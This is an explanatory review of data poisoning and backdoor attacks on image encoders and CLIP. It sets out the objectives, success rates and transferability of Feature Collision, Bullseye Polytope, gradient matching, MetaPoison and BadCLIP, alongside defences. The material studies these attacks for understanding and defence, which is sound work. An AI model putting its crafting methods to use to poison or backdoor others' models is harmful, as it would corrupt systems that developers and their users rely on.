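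The proof doesn't use the firm's other photos, its learning rate or its random seed. These matter only if they affect whether the trained layer labels all the poisons "permitted". If the layer does, the seller doesn't need to know anything about them.

Suppose an encoder computes only two features and maps the target to (2, 1) and four poisons to (1, 1), (3, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The mean of the poisons is (2, 1), so the Bullseye Polytope loss is zero. Suppose training then produces a linear layer that labels a point (x, y) "permitted" when its score, x − y + 1, is positive. The poisons score 1, 3, 3 and 1, and the target scores their mean, 2. Another linear layer would give different scores, but the target's score would still be the mean of the poisons' scores, so it would be positive whenever all four of theirs are.

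Suppose the firm actually uses another encoder, φ′, which gives the same five images different features. Say the poisons are at (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the target is at (4, 1), outside their hull. A layer that labels a point "permitted" when 3 − x is positive gives the poisons scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and the target a score of −1, so it fits all the poisons' labels and still recognises the knife.

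Such a layer exists whenever the target is outside the hull. A boundary halfway between the target and the closest point of the hull, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the target from all the poisons.

The attack may still succeed without the guarantee. A layer that used 5 − x instead would label all five images "permitted". Which layer the firm gets depends on its other photos, and real knife photos near the target make the first layer, which defeats the attack, more likely. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks on unfamiliar encoders failed mainly because the training set contained real images of the target's class close to the target.

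The example also shows why centring helps. The four original poisons form a diamond whose nearest edge is about 0.71 from the centre. If Convex Polytope had left the target at (2.4, 1.5), the nearest edge would be 0.07 away, and a tiny change in the features could move the target outside the diamond.

In a real encoder, however, the hull is extremely thin. ResNet-18, a small image network, computes 512 features, while 25 poisons span at most 24 dimensions. The hull has no thickness at all in the other 488, so almost any change of encoder puts the target outside it. Even on the known encoder, the optimiser may only get the target close to the hull. What matters then is how close. If the target is at distance ρ from the hull, its lead over class i is at least

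min_j d_i(z_j) − ρ‖w_m − w_i‖

The target therefore still gets the poisons' label if ρ is smaller than the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest poison. An attacker with the exact weights can measure ρ and make it small. ρ may be large on an encoder the attacker has never seen, and we can only find out how often by experiment.

### What the exact weights are worth

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the experiment with a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photos in 100 classes. The victim froze its encoder and trained an output layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Of these images, 25 were poisons, and the attacker could change each of their pixels by at most 8 of 255 levels. They ran each attack 100 times with random targets and classes. The attacker always crafted the poisons on the same ResNet-18, and the victim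 used either that network or one with a different architecture.

This comparison changes the architecture and the weights together, so it can't show which of them the attacker needs. Aghakhani and colleagues separated the two by testing the published poisons on another ResNet-18 with different weights and on two more architectures. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are for TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, where the attacker had a VGG16 network and 250 poisons.

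| Attack | Exact weights | Same architecture, other weights | Four other architectures | TinyImageNet, exact weights | TinyImageNet, other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 10 | 6–9 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 4–8 | 14 | 1 |
| Feature Collision | 22 | 6 | 4–7 | 49 | 2 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 6 | 3–14 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5 | 5 | 4–7 | 3 | 1 |

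Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by 75 percentage points when the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact weights. It fell another 2.5 points on average when the attacker didn't know the architecture either, which is within the noise, because a success rate near 10% has a standard error of about 3 points in 100 trials. In this test, then, knowing the architecture without the weights gave the attacker almost no advantage. Fingerprinting tests by Chen and colleagues also suggest that the exact weights matter, since images optimised on one version of AlexNet could be used to distinguish it from another version with different weights.

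The remaining 10% may not all be due to the attack. The ResNet-18 victims in this benchmark classified only about 80% of ordinary test images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would assign about 2% of random targets to the attacker's chosen class even without poison.

The figures for the two weaker targeted attacks are less certain. In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues report 16% for Feature Collision and 24% for Convex Polytope with the exact weights, instead of 22% and 33%. Both sets of figures show a clear black-box gap, and the Bullseye Polytope figures are the same in both.

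An attacker who crafts poisons on one encoder succeeds far more often with the exact weights than without them, even when using many poisons. With 250 poisons, Feature Collision succeeded 93% of the time with the exact weights and 17% without them. That many poisons covers every image in the poisoned class, and an outside attacker is unlikely to control them all. Crafting on several encoders at once narrows the gap much more than adding poisons does.

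### Attacks with almost no gap

The two backdoor attacks in the table did about as well without the exact weights as with them. But they hardly worked in either case, and a success rate of 5% can't fall by much, so the similar results don't show that backdoors are independent of the weights.

The Hidden Trigger Backdoor adds a trigger to Feature Collision. The attacker gives the poisons the features of an image that carries the trigger patch, and later adds the patch to any image they want the model to misclassify. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attack in a setting closer to the original one, with 800 poisons and a larger patch. It succeeded 69% of the time with the exact weights and 2% of the time on a ResNet-18 that the attacker had not seen. Part of this drop comes from the change of network, since the attack succeeded only 18% of the time on a ResNet-18 whose exact weights the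 attacker had, but that is still well above 2%.

The Clean-Label Backdoor's success doesn't depend on a shared encoder, so a public checkpoint would add little. The attack is meant for victims that train a whole network from scratch. The attacker first changes the images so that they are hard to classify from their content, then adds a patch, which the model learns to rely on instead. With 500 poisons and twice the pixel budget, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on a victim trained from scratch with a different architecture from the attacker's. But under the benchmark's stricter limits, it succeeded only 1% of the time on victims trained from scratch.

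### How far the result carries

The comparison of weights with architecture comes from one small network and one set of poisons. On TinyImageNet, nobody tested the poisons on a second frozen VGG16 with different weights. One result on that dataset suggests that architecture may sometimes matter more than the exact weights. Bullseye Polytope's poisons succeeded in 44% of trials when the victim trained a VGG16 from random weights, far more often than on frozen encoders of other architectures. With only 25 trials, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Training from scratch also lets the poisons influence every layer, which they can't do when the encoder is frozen. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, also reports that attacks transfer better when the surrogate is about as complex as the victim model.

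Knowledge of the pretraining data matters too. Most of the tests by Aghakhani and colleagues used surrogates trained on the same images as the victim's encoder, which an attacker may not be able to do. When the surrogates and the victim's encoder shared no training images, success fell to 20–25%, even though the attacker crafted the poisons on many surrogates and could change pixels about three times as much as in the benchmark.

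Enlarging the victim's dataset weakens some attacks more than others. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisons at 1% and increased the dataset from 2,500 to 50,000 images. With the exact weights, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 33% to 4%, while Feature Collision's only fell from 22% to 18%. Convex Polytope's decline would make sense if an output layer with a few thousand weights can no longer fit every poison, but this can't be the whole explanation because Feature Collision declined much less.

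Even 25 poisons may be a lot for a real attacker, since they make up a tenth of the 250 images in their class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. For nine of the ten classes, the largest source supplied fewer than 10 of the 100. A seller who controls one website would probably supply a smaller share of the firm's spoon photos than the one tenth the benchmark allows.

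The benchmark's victims also did not look for poisons. The firm has the same encoder as the seller, so it can check whether a photo's label matches the labels of the photos closest to it in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this defence with five poisons among 500 images. Comparing each image with its ten nearest neighbours cut their attack's success rate from 42.5% to zero, but also removed about 21 clean images. With ten poisons, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time under the same check, and the victim had to compare 22 neighbours to stop nearly all attacks. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tests another defence, which works during training. It cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate across the benchmark's 100 setups from 86%, almost exactly the original result, to 1%.

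In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that average success rates hide large differences between targets. They tried to make models trained from scratch misclassify 100 photos of planes as each of the nine other classes. The attacks had an average success rate of 79%, but 59% of them worked in every trial and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The benchmark's 85% average could likewise mean that attacks are nearly certain to succeed on some targets, while others are fairly safe.

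Xu and colleagues also show how to estimate a target's difficulty without running an attack. They take a clean model with weights w and compute g, the gradient of its loss on the target with the attacker's label. The poisoning distance is the smallest step along −g that changes the prediction to that label:

δ = min { η > 0 : f(t; w − ηg) = attacker's label }

They propose this partly so that defenders can find and protect vulnerable images. But a seller who has the public encoder could also compute δ, after training an output layer on similar photos. If the seller has several photos of the knife, knowing the weights could help them choose the easiest target as well as craft the poisons.

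Neither later paper repeats the comparison between exact and other weights. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* uses the same encoder for attacker and victim, and Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker and use ResNet-18 and VGG16. The evidence for a large gap therefore still comes only from the benchmark's small convolutional networks and low-resolution photos. Larger photos give an attacker more pixels to adjust, which may be why Bullseye Polytope did even better on TinyImageNet with the exact weights, though Convex Polytope did worse there. It is harder to guess how often poisons would transfer between modern encoders. Those trained on similar web data might have more similar features than the benchmark's networks do, which would shrink the gap.

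### Lowering accuracy across the board

A competitor might want the marketplace's classifier to fail on everything, not just on one photo. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack on frozen encoders in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. Their attacker knows the exact encoder, the clean training data and the training procedure, which is more than the seller or a competitor would normally know. The results therefore show roughly what these methods can do under conditions that are very favourable to the attacker.

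Their starting point is a method called gradient cancelling. The attacker first picks a bad output layer Ŵ by altering the weights of a good one directly. The aim is then to find poisons that make the victim's training end at Ŵ. Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero, so the poisons have to cancel the gradient from the clean data:

Σ_clean ∇ℓ(x; Ŵ) + Σ_poison ∇ℓ(x; Ŵ) = 0

For a linear output layer trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one image x is φ(x)(q − y)ᵀ, where φ(x) is the encoder's feature vector, q is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a one for the image's label and zeros elsewhere. The attacker needs the encoder φ to compute this gradient. Because the loss is convex in the linear layer's weights, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and training should end up there. Neither is guaranteed when a deep network is trained from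 scratch.

Cancelling the clean gradient is hard with few poisons. If there are 3% as many poisons as clean images, their average gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the average clean gradient and point in the opposite direction. The factor q − y is never large, so much of the increase may have to come from extreme features φ(x), and therefore from extreme images.

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet, with an output layer for CIFAR-10. Adding 1,500 poisons to 50,000 clean images lowered accuracy by 39.35 points, from 93.03% to 53.68%. But the poisons looked like noise, and their pixel values were about 290 times larger than those of clean images, too large for an ordinary image file to store. When Lu and colleagues kept the pixels within the normal range and penalised differences from a real photo, accuracy fell by only 4.40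 points.

They suspected that part of the problem was the difficulty of optimising everything at once, so they split the attack into three stages:

1. Choose the bad output layer Ŵ, as before.
2. Ignore images for the moment and look for feature vectors ζ that cancel the clean gradient.
3. Find images that look natural and have features close to ζ.

The second stage worked almost perfectly. If an attacker could insert feature vectors directly into the training set, accuracy would fall by 43.02 points. The third stage is harder because a natural-looking image with the required features may not exist. Lu and colleagues first trained a decoder to turn features back into images, but the resulting poisons lowered the victim's accuracy by only 5.11 points.

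Their other method, feature matching, did much better. For each vector ζ, the attacker takes the training image b with the closest features and minimises

‖φ(x) − ζ‖² + β‖x − b‖²

This is the Feature Collision objective with ζ in place of the target's features. It lowered accuracy by 21.53 points with β = 0.25 and by 33.45 points with β = 0.1. The smaller β lets the images differ more from real photos.

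However, most of that recovery came from a minority of poisons with pixel values outside the normal range. These made up about 12% of the poisons with β = 0.25 and about 18% with the more aggressive β = 0.1. After Lu and colleagues removed them, the losses were only 7.21 and 6.65 points, so the more aggressive setting did slightly worse. Feature matching still beat the direct attack's 4.40 points, but by less than three points.

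The pattern was similar for other encoders and tasks. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in points, with 3 poisons for every 100 clean images. ViT-base is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet, and PatchCamelyon is a collection of tissue scans, some of which show cancer.

| Encoder and task | Clean accuracy | No limits on images | Natural-looking, direct | Feature matching, outliers removed |
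|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| ViT-base, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The CLIP row uses the weights that OpenAI released, so this attack works on an encoder that real developers use. The last row, with two classes and 5,000 training images, is otherwise closest to the marketplace firm's situation, and it shows the most damage. Lu and colleagues suggest that a task very unlike the pretraining data may be easier to poison. A firm would probably notice a 15-point drop in accuracy, however, whereas a targeted attack hardly affects overall accuracy.

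Lu and colleagues always crafted the poisons on the victim's own encoder, so their experiments don't measure how much of the damage depends on knowing the weights. They do show that near-complete knowledge isn't enough for a devastating attack of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a white-box attacker with 1,500 natural-looking poisons lowered accuracy by about seven points, while 25 poisons were usually enough to change the predicted label of one chosen image in the smaller benchmark.

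Lu and colleagues also tested unlearnable examples, for which the attacker adds slight noise to every training image. The noise predicts the label so well that the model learns the noise instead of the content of the images. This lowers accuracy by about 75 points for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With the frozen ImageNet encoder, accuracy fell by only 7.88 points, probably because a frozen encoder can't develop new features that respond to the noise, as a network trained from scratch can. When the victim started from the same pretrained encoder but retrained all its weights, accuracy fell by 29.04 points.

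## Do the poisons still work when the victim retrains the encoder?

If the marketplace firm freezes its encoder, the doctored spoon image stays next to the knife image in feature space throughout training. Fine-tuning all the weights changes the features of both images, so the seller has to craft the poison for an encoder that doesn't exist yet.

Let φ₀ be the public encoder, φ₁ the same encoder after fine-tuning, and s(x) = φ₁(x) − φ₀(x) the shift in the features of an image x. For a poison p and a target t,

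φ₁(p) − φ₁(t) = [φ₀(p) − φ₀(t)] + [s(p) − s(t)]

If the two images have equal features at the start, the first bracket is zero, and

φ₁(p) − φ₁(t) = s(p) − s(t)

After retraining, the distance between the poison and the target equals the difference between their shifts, so even a large shift doesn't weaken the seller's attack if both images move in the same way. For Bullseye Polytope, which centres the target among several poisons, the poisons' average shift has to match the target's.

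For a small change Δ in the weights, s(p) − s(t) is roughly (J(p) − J(t))Δ, as in the first section. Plain gradient descent moves the weights at most the learning rate times the number of steps times the largest gradient. A low learning rate and few steps therefore limit how far poison and target can separate. Adapters such as LoRA may also limit this separation, because they allow only certain changes to the weights.

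### How retraining separates a poison from its target

The firm trains on the poison, a spoon, but not on the target, a knife. At the start, the encoder places the spoon among the knives although its label is "permitted", so the spoon has a high loss and produces a large gradient. With a frozen encoder, training can reduce that loss only by moving the decision boundary, which usually puts the knife on the wrong side too. With full fine-tuning, training can correct the spoon's features without changing the knife's.

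Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining the encoder separated a poison from its target. They took a small version of the image network AlexNet, already trained on CIFAR-10, and retrained all its weights for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the same images plus one poisoned frog image. Before retraining, the poison's features overlapped with those of the target, an airplane. Afterwards, the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, the target's were still among those of the other airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. In their frozen-encoder test, the boundary had rotated by 23 degrees.

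Small changes to the weights were enough to separate the two images in this test. The learning rate was 0.0000185, and the optimiser, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The roughly 3,900 steps could therefore move each weight by about 0.07 at most.

A toy encoder shows how retraining can separate the doctored spoon from the knife. Suppose it computes a single feature by multiplying each property of an image by a weight and adding the results. High values mean "knife" and low values mean "permitted". Every public weight is 1, so the knife, with 2 units of property A, and the spoon, with 2 units of property B, both get the value 2. Retraining lowers the spoon's value by reducing the weight on B, which doesn't change the knife's value.

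Now suppose the seller blends 30% of the knife photo into the spoon, which then has 0.6 units of A and 1.4 of B. Its value is still 2. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the amount of that property in the spoon, so it lowers the spoon's value in proportion to 0.6² + 1.4² = 2.32 and the knife's in proportion to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, about half as much. If there are 50 such spoons, each with a different property in place of B, all 50 change the weight for A, but only one changes each of the other weights. The same calculation then gives about 20 for each spoon and 60 for the knife, so the knife's value falls three times as much as each spoon's.

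Shafahi and colleagues used this kind of blending, which they call watermarking. With 50 poisons made from different photos of dogs, each overlaid with the target bird at 30% opacity, the retrained network labelled the bird a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. Success rose with the number of poisons and was lower at 20% opacity. The decision boundary again barely moved, but this time training pulled the target in among the poisons' class. The attack failed if it lacked the optimised pixels, the watermark or the variety of base images. It worked better on unusual targets, succeeding for 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network recognised least confidently, compared with 53% of random airplanes.

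### Matching gradients instead of features

An attacker can also estimate a poison's effect on training directly. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target when it has the attacker's label, g_p the gradient from the poisons and g_c the gradient from the victim's clean data. After one training step with learning rate η, the target's loss changes by roughly

−η g_t · (g_c + g_p)

The attacker wants this to be negative. The attacker can calculate g_t and g_p near the public weights θ₀ before the victim starts training. A similar first-order argument helps explain how a model can pick up traits from the outputs of another model with the same starting weights.

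Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, turned this idea into an attack called gradient matching. It adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It compares only their directions because their sizes vary greatly during training. If the poisons' gradient points the same way as the target's, a victim that trains on the poisons also learns the attacker's label for the target.

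Geiping and colleagues proved that the target's loss falls at every step if the victim's total gradient keeps a positive cosine similarity with g_t and the steps are small enough. The cosine condition is hard to meet because it must hold throughout training, while the attacker optimises the cosine at only one set of weights. An attacker who knows the checkpoint can choose weights on or near the path that fine-tuning will take.

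The gradients still depend on the output layer, which the firm has yet to train, so the seller would need similar photos with similar labels to train a substitute. The seller also doesn't know the clean gradient, g_c. Geiping and colleagues leave it out of their attack, which uses only the poisoned images and one set of trained weights, but a large g_c can cancel the effect of the poisons. In their tests on a network trained from scratch, clean data alone tended to raise the target's loss under the attacker's label.

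Augmentation is easier for the attacker to deal with. Gradient matching succeeded in 100% of trials on CIFAR-10 when neither side used random crops and flips, but in 32.5% when only the victim used them. Success recovered to 91.25% when the attacker also applied them while crafting the poisons. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim augments its images should probably assume that it does.

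Geiping and colleagues tested only victims that trained from scratch, and a public checkpoint still helped the attacker. For ImageNet, they used publicly available pretrained models as surrogates and crafted poisons in under four hours on a GPU. Altering 0.05% of the images gave 80% success against ResNet-18 networks that started from random weights. They also compared gradient matching with older objectives in the same framework, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 3.75%, and Feature Collision 1.25%.

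Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, did test full fine-tuning. Their attack simulates two steps of the victim's training:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁)

Here L is the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, and α is the learning rate. The attacker then changes the poisons' pixels to lower the target's loss at θ₂, and repeats this from other points in training. One experiment copied Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning test and gave the attacker the same pretrained weights as the victim. About 25 poisons without a watermark, among 50,000 images, were enough for 100% success. The poisons' features didn't collide with the target's even before fine-tuning, so a firm that looks for poisons by comparing the labels of neighbouring images might miss them.

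By comparison, 500 poisons gave success rates of 40–90% when victims trained from scratch. This suggests that knowing the starting point helps the attacker a great deal, but the two tests also used different networks and training lengths. The attacker in the fine-tuning test also had the victim's own clean images and used them in the simulated steps.

### Attacks without the victim's exact weights

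*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* tested Convex Polytope on victims that retrained every layer. The attacker had 12 surrogates of four architectures, trained on the same images as the victim's encoder, but did not have any victim's weights. The victim fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of them poisoned photos of ships, and the attacker wanted it to label one particular frog a ship. Poisons whose features surrounded the frog's only in the last layer almost always failed.

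The attack did much better when the poisons surrounded the target at several depths in the network, succeeding more than 60% of the time on each victim whose architecture was among the surrogates. The derivation above suggests that this is because the gradient for a layer's weights depends on the layer's input. If the poisons and the target look alike at each layer, a change to the weights that moves the poisons is more likely to move the target as well.

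Aghakhani and colleagues repeated this test with Bullseye Polytope, also applied at several depths, and raised the average success rate across eight victims by 18.25 percentage points. The increase was 26.75 points when they averaged each poison's features over three random draws of dropout, which imitates having more surrogates by switching off some of a surrogate's neurons.

Neither attack transferred well to GoogLeNet. In Aghakhani and colleagues' test, none of the attack's versions worked on it, though they did transfer to three other architectures that weren't among the surrogates. GoogLeNet's design differs more from the surrogates' designs, so fine-tuning probably changed its features differently from theirs. An attacker who knew the victim used GoogLeNet could have added it to the surrogates, as both papers did in their frozen-encoder tests, but neither paper tested this with full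 fine-tuning.

A success rate above 60% without the victim's weights leaves less room for a public checkpoint to improve the attack. But the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 25 of 255 levels, three times the limit in the frozen-encoder benchmark, and had the victim's pretraining data. Measuring the black-box gap would require crafting poisons by the same method with and without the exact starting weights, then testing both sets on the same retrained victim. The closest comparison is a pair of Feature Collision tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Against ResNet-18 victims, the attack succeeded 4% of the time with the exact weights and 4% when the attacker crafted the poisons on a version of AlexNet. The weights made no measurable difference, but only because the attack rarely succeeded either way.

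### Did the early tests reuse the pretraining data?

Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that the early papers had not tested real transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned on the same data, the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so their attacker in effect altered the original training data for the last few epochs. Huang and colleagues used the same setup.

Reusing the data could help the attacker in two ways. A network that already fits its clean images gets almost no gradient from them, so g_c is close to zero and the poisons have most of the influence. Shafahi and colleagues' network had 100% training accuracy before they added any poisons. The classes also haven't changed, so the victim keeps its old output layer, which the attacker knows too. A firm that adapts CLIP to find knives has new images and a new output layer, so the attacker would have neither advantage.

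The objection applies less to the Convex Polytope experiments, which excluded the fine-tuning images from pretraining. But those images came from the same collection and the same ten classes as the pretraining images.

To see how much overlap mattered, Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-100 and had victims adapt them to CIFAR-10. Feature Collision's success fell from 92% to 16%. This supports the objection less than the size of the drop suggests, because the 92% came from AlexNet, so both the network and the data had changed. The table adds their results for ResNet-18 with overlapping data, in percent. The attacker had the exact pretrained weights throughout.

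| Attack | Original network, overlapping data | ResNet-18, overlapping data | ResNet-18, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92 | 4 | 16 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69 | 18 | 25 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 88 | 100 |

All three attacks did somewhat better with separate data when the architecture stayed the same. The large drops came from replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18. The 12-point gains for Feature Collision and Convex Polytope are larger than chance would usually produce in 100 trials, but the 7-point gain for the Hidden Trigger Backdoor is not. The separate data may not have caused these gains, because a CIFAR-100 encoder also classifies CIFAR-10 images less accurately, which may make targets easier to flip. Either way, the results don't support the idea that data overlap explains the early successes.

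These tests provide even less evidence about full fine-tuning. In the Convex Polytope and Hidden Trigger tests, the victim retrained only the output layer. In the original Feature Collision test, the victim retrained every layer, but the description of the CIFAR-100 test of the same attack doesn't make clear whether the encoder stayed frozen.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested a larger change of data using photos of cars on a rotating platform, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The attacker, again without the victim's exact weights, tried to make a CIFAR-10 model with all its layers retrained label a car as a frog. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%. The paper describes the victim as fine-tuned on the car photos, but it also reports the same settings as its earlier test, where victims were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and "frog" is a CIFAR-10 class. If the car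 photos served only as targets, the result shows that poisons can work on an unfamiliar kind of target, but not that they survive a change of task.

### How far encoders move in practice

The error of a first-order estimate, relative to the effect it predicts, grows roughly in proportion to the change in the weights. Gradients computed on the public checkpoint should therefore give good estimates for the language models whose weights moved by less than 1%, and poor estimates for the satellite-image encoders, whose weights typically moved by almost half their original size.

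But an attacker can't predict from the size of the change whether a particular poison will survive, as the single frog poison showed. The fingerprinting tests by Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring s(p) − s(t), because they also relied on pairs of images with nearly equal features. Those tests generally became less accurate as victims retrained more of the network, even though neither image was in the training data. A poison is subject to this general drift and also to the pressure of training on its own label.

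None of the poisoning experiments above used adapters, but the first step of LoRA is simple enough to work out. Of its two added matrices, B starts at zero and A at random values, so only B changes in that step. Let x_p and x_t be what enters the layer for the poison and the target, and let e be the gradient of the poison's loss with respect to the layer's output. The step then changes the layer's output for the target by

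−η e (Ax_p · Ax_t)

With full fine-tuning, the change would be −η e (x_p · x_t). The attacker doesn't know A, but because A is random, Ax_p · Ax_t is on average proportional to x_p · x_t. Poisons built for full fine-tuning should therefore push a LoRA victim in roughly the intended direction. The push is noisy if A has only four rows, though some of the noise should average out over many layers. If x_p and x_t are equal, the poison and the target move by the same amount at that layer, whatever A is, so poisons that match the target at several depths are a natural choice against LoRA.

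## What has been shown for CLIP and other shared image-text encoders?

Most of the frozen-encoder and retraining experiments so far used small image classifiers. CLIP is a more important test because developers build many kinds of systems on the same few sets of weights. A poison crafted on one CLIP encoder might work against a photo classifier, a search engine and a chatbot that accepts images.

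### One feature space for images and text

CLIP's image and text features have the same length, so a developer can compare any image with any caption. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j in a batch of N matching pairs. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ_i log p_i, where p_i = exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)

Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to image i's own caption out of all N captions, and τ sets how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the closest caption. CLIP also applies this loss with images and captions swapped. The gradient of L with respect to s_ii is −(1 − p_i)/τ, so a pair hardly changes the weights when p_i is already close to 1.

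Developers reuse the two encoders in different ways. A classifier can compare a photo with captions such as "a photo of a knife" and pick the closest, without any further training. A search engine stores the features of its images and returns the images whose features are closest to those of the user's query. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often pass features from CLIP's image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 does this, and its developers freeze the image encoder during fine-tuning. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, describes this freezing as common practice. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder but have a separate network for images. An attacker who knows that a product uses CLIP also needs to know which of the encoders it uses.

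### Poisoning CLIP without using its weights

Suppose the marketplace firm also fine-tunes CLIP on its listings so that customers can search for photos by typing. Yang, He and colleagues (2023) attacked this kind of system in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's public CLIP for ten epochs on image-caption pairs, a few of which had the wrong caption.

The first of three attacks paired captions about sheep with a single aeroplane photo, so that searches for sheep would return that photo. The second used many aeroplane photos, so that searches for sheep would return aeroplane photos the model had never seen. The third made two such swaps at once, sheep for aeroplanes and sofas for birds. On the smaller dataset, Flickr-PASCAL, the single-image and single-swap attacks needed only 25 poisoned images with five captions each, or 0.08% of the training pairs.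 On the larger COCO dataset, where the swap was boats for dogs, these attacks used 284 images, or about 0.24%. The double swap took about twice as many on each dataset.

The table gives the percentage of searches that returned a target image among the first ten results, without and with the attack.

| Attack | Flickr-PASCAL | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen image | 3.2 → 96.8 | 3.6 → 78.4 |
| One class for another | 20.0 → 93.6 | 11.6 → 51.6 |
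| Two swaps, first pair of classes | 21.6 → 97.6 | 12.0 → 60.4 |
| Two swaps, second pair of classes | 20.8 → 55.2 | 3.2 → 51.6 |

The wrong images usually ranked near the top of the results but not first. In the single swap, an aeroplane came first in 28% of searches for sheep, and a dog in 1.2% of searches for boats. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

The results were similar for three of CLIP's image encoders, the largest of which has about three times as many parameters as the others. This is to be expected, because Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture and makes the poisons without using the encoder or its weights. Access to the encoder therefore gives this attack no advantage, and the attack should work just as well on a private encoder.

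Freezing one of the two encoders also did little to stop the attack, because either encoder can learn the false association on its own. Over five repetitions of the sheep-for-aeroplane swap, the attack put an aeroplane in the first ten results for 95.8% of searches when both encoders were trainable, 95.5% when the text encoder was frozen, and 88.3% when the image encoder was frozen.

Poisoned pairs whose captions don't match their images are easy to detect. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each image and its caption using a public CLIP model other than the victim's. The distances were around 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned ones. Removing every pair above 0.80 cut the attack's success from 93.6% to 1.6%, so the public checkpoint helped the defender. Further fine-tuning on clean data also removed the poison's effect, and success fell to 3.2% after 50 training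 steps. An attacker who can study CLIP's weights might be able to avoid both defenses.

### BadCLIP: a trigger that CLIP already half recognises

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, planted a backdoor that makes CLIP label any image with a small patch as a banana. Each poison is an image of something else with the patch added, together with a real caption for a banana photo. In older backdoor attacks the patch is arbitrary, so the model has to learn from nothing that it means "banana". Liang and colleagues instead optimise the patch on the public CLIP weights before they poison anything. They minimise

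L_text + λ₁ max(0, D_banana − λ₂ D_original + η)

L_text is CLIP's own loss for matching the patched image to banana captions. D_banana is the distance between the features of the patched image and those of real banana photos, and D_original is the distance from the same image without the patch. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and η set the balance between these terms. The resulting patch moves almost any image towards bananas in CLIP's feature space.

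The gradient formula explains why such poisons need only small changes to the weights. If an arbitrary patch gives the banana caption a probability of 0.01, the factor 1 − p is 0.99. If the optimised patch raises the probability to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1, and the poisoned pair's gradient with respect to the similarity is only about a tenth as large. Liang and colleagues wanted small changes because large ones are easier to detect. They also wanted the patched images to have features like those of real bananas, so that later training on clean banana photos would not contradict the backdoor.

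In the main experiment, 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs carried a patch that covered about 0.5% of the image. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for BadCLIP and two older attacks whose triggers don't depend on CLIP's weights. BadNet adds a fixed patch, and Blended mixes a pattern into the whole image. CleanCLIP is a fine-tuning method designed to remove backdoors from CLIP. The last column shows results after training a new output layer on clean images with the poisoned image encoder frozen.

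| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.3 | 64.5 | 17.1 | 0.2 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 57.9 | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 99.1 |

The weights hardly help the attacker plant the backdoor, since the older attacks already succeed more than 96% of the time. They do seem to help a great deal in making it last, since after CleanCLIP the optimised patch succeeds about 70 percentage points more often than the older attacks. Liang and colleagues also chose which images to poison more carefully, but this accounts for only about two of those points.

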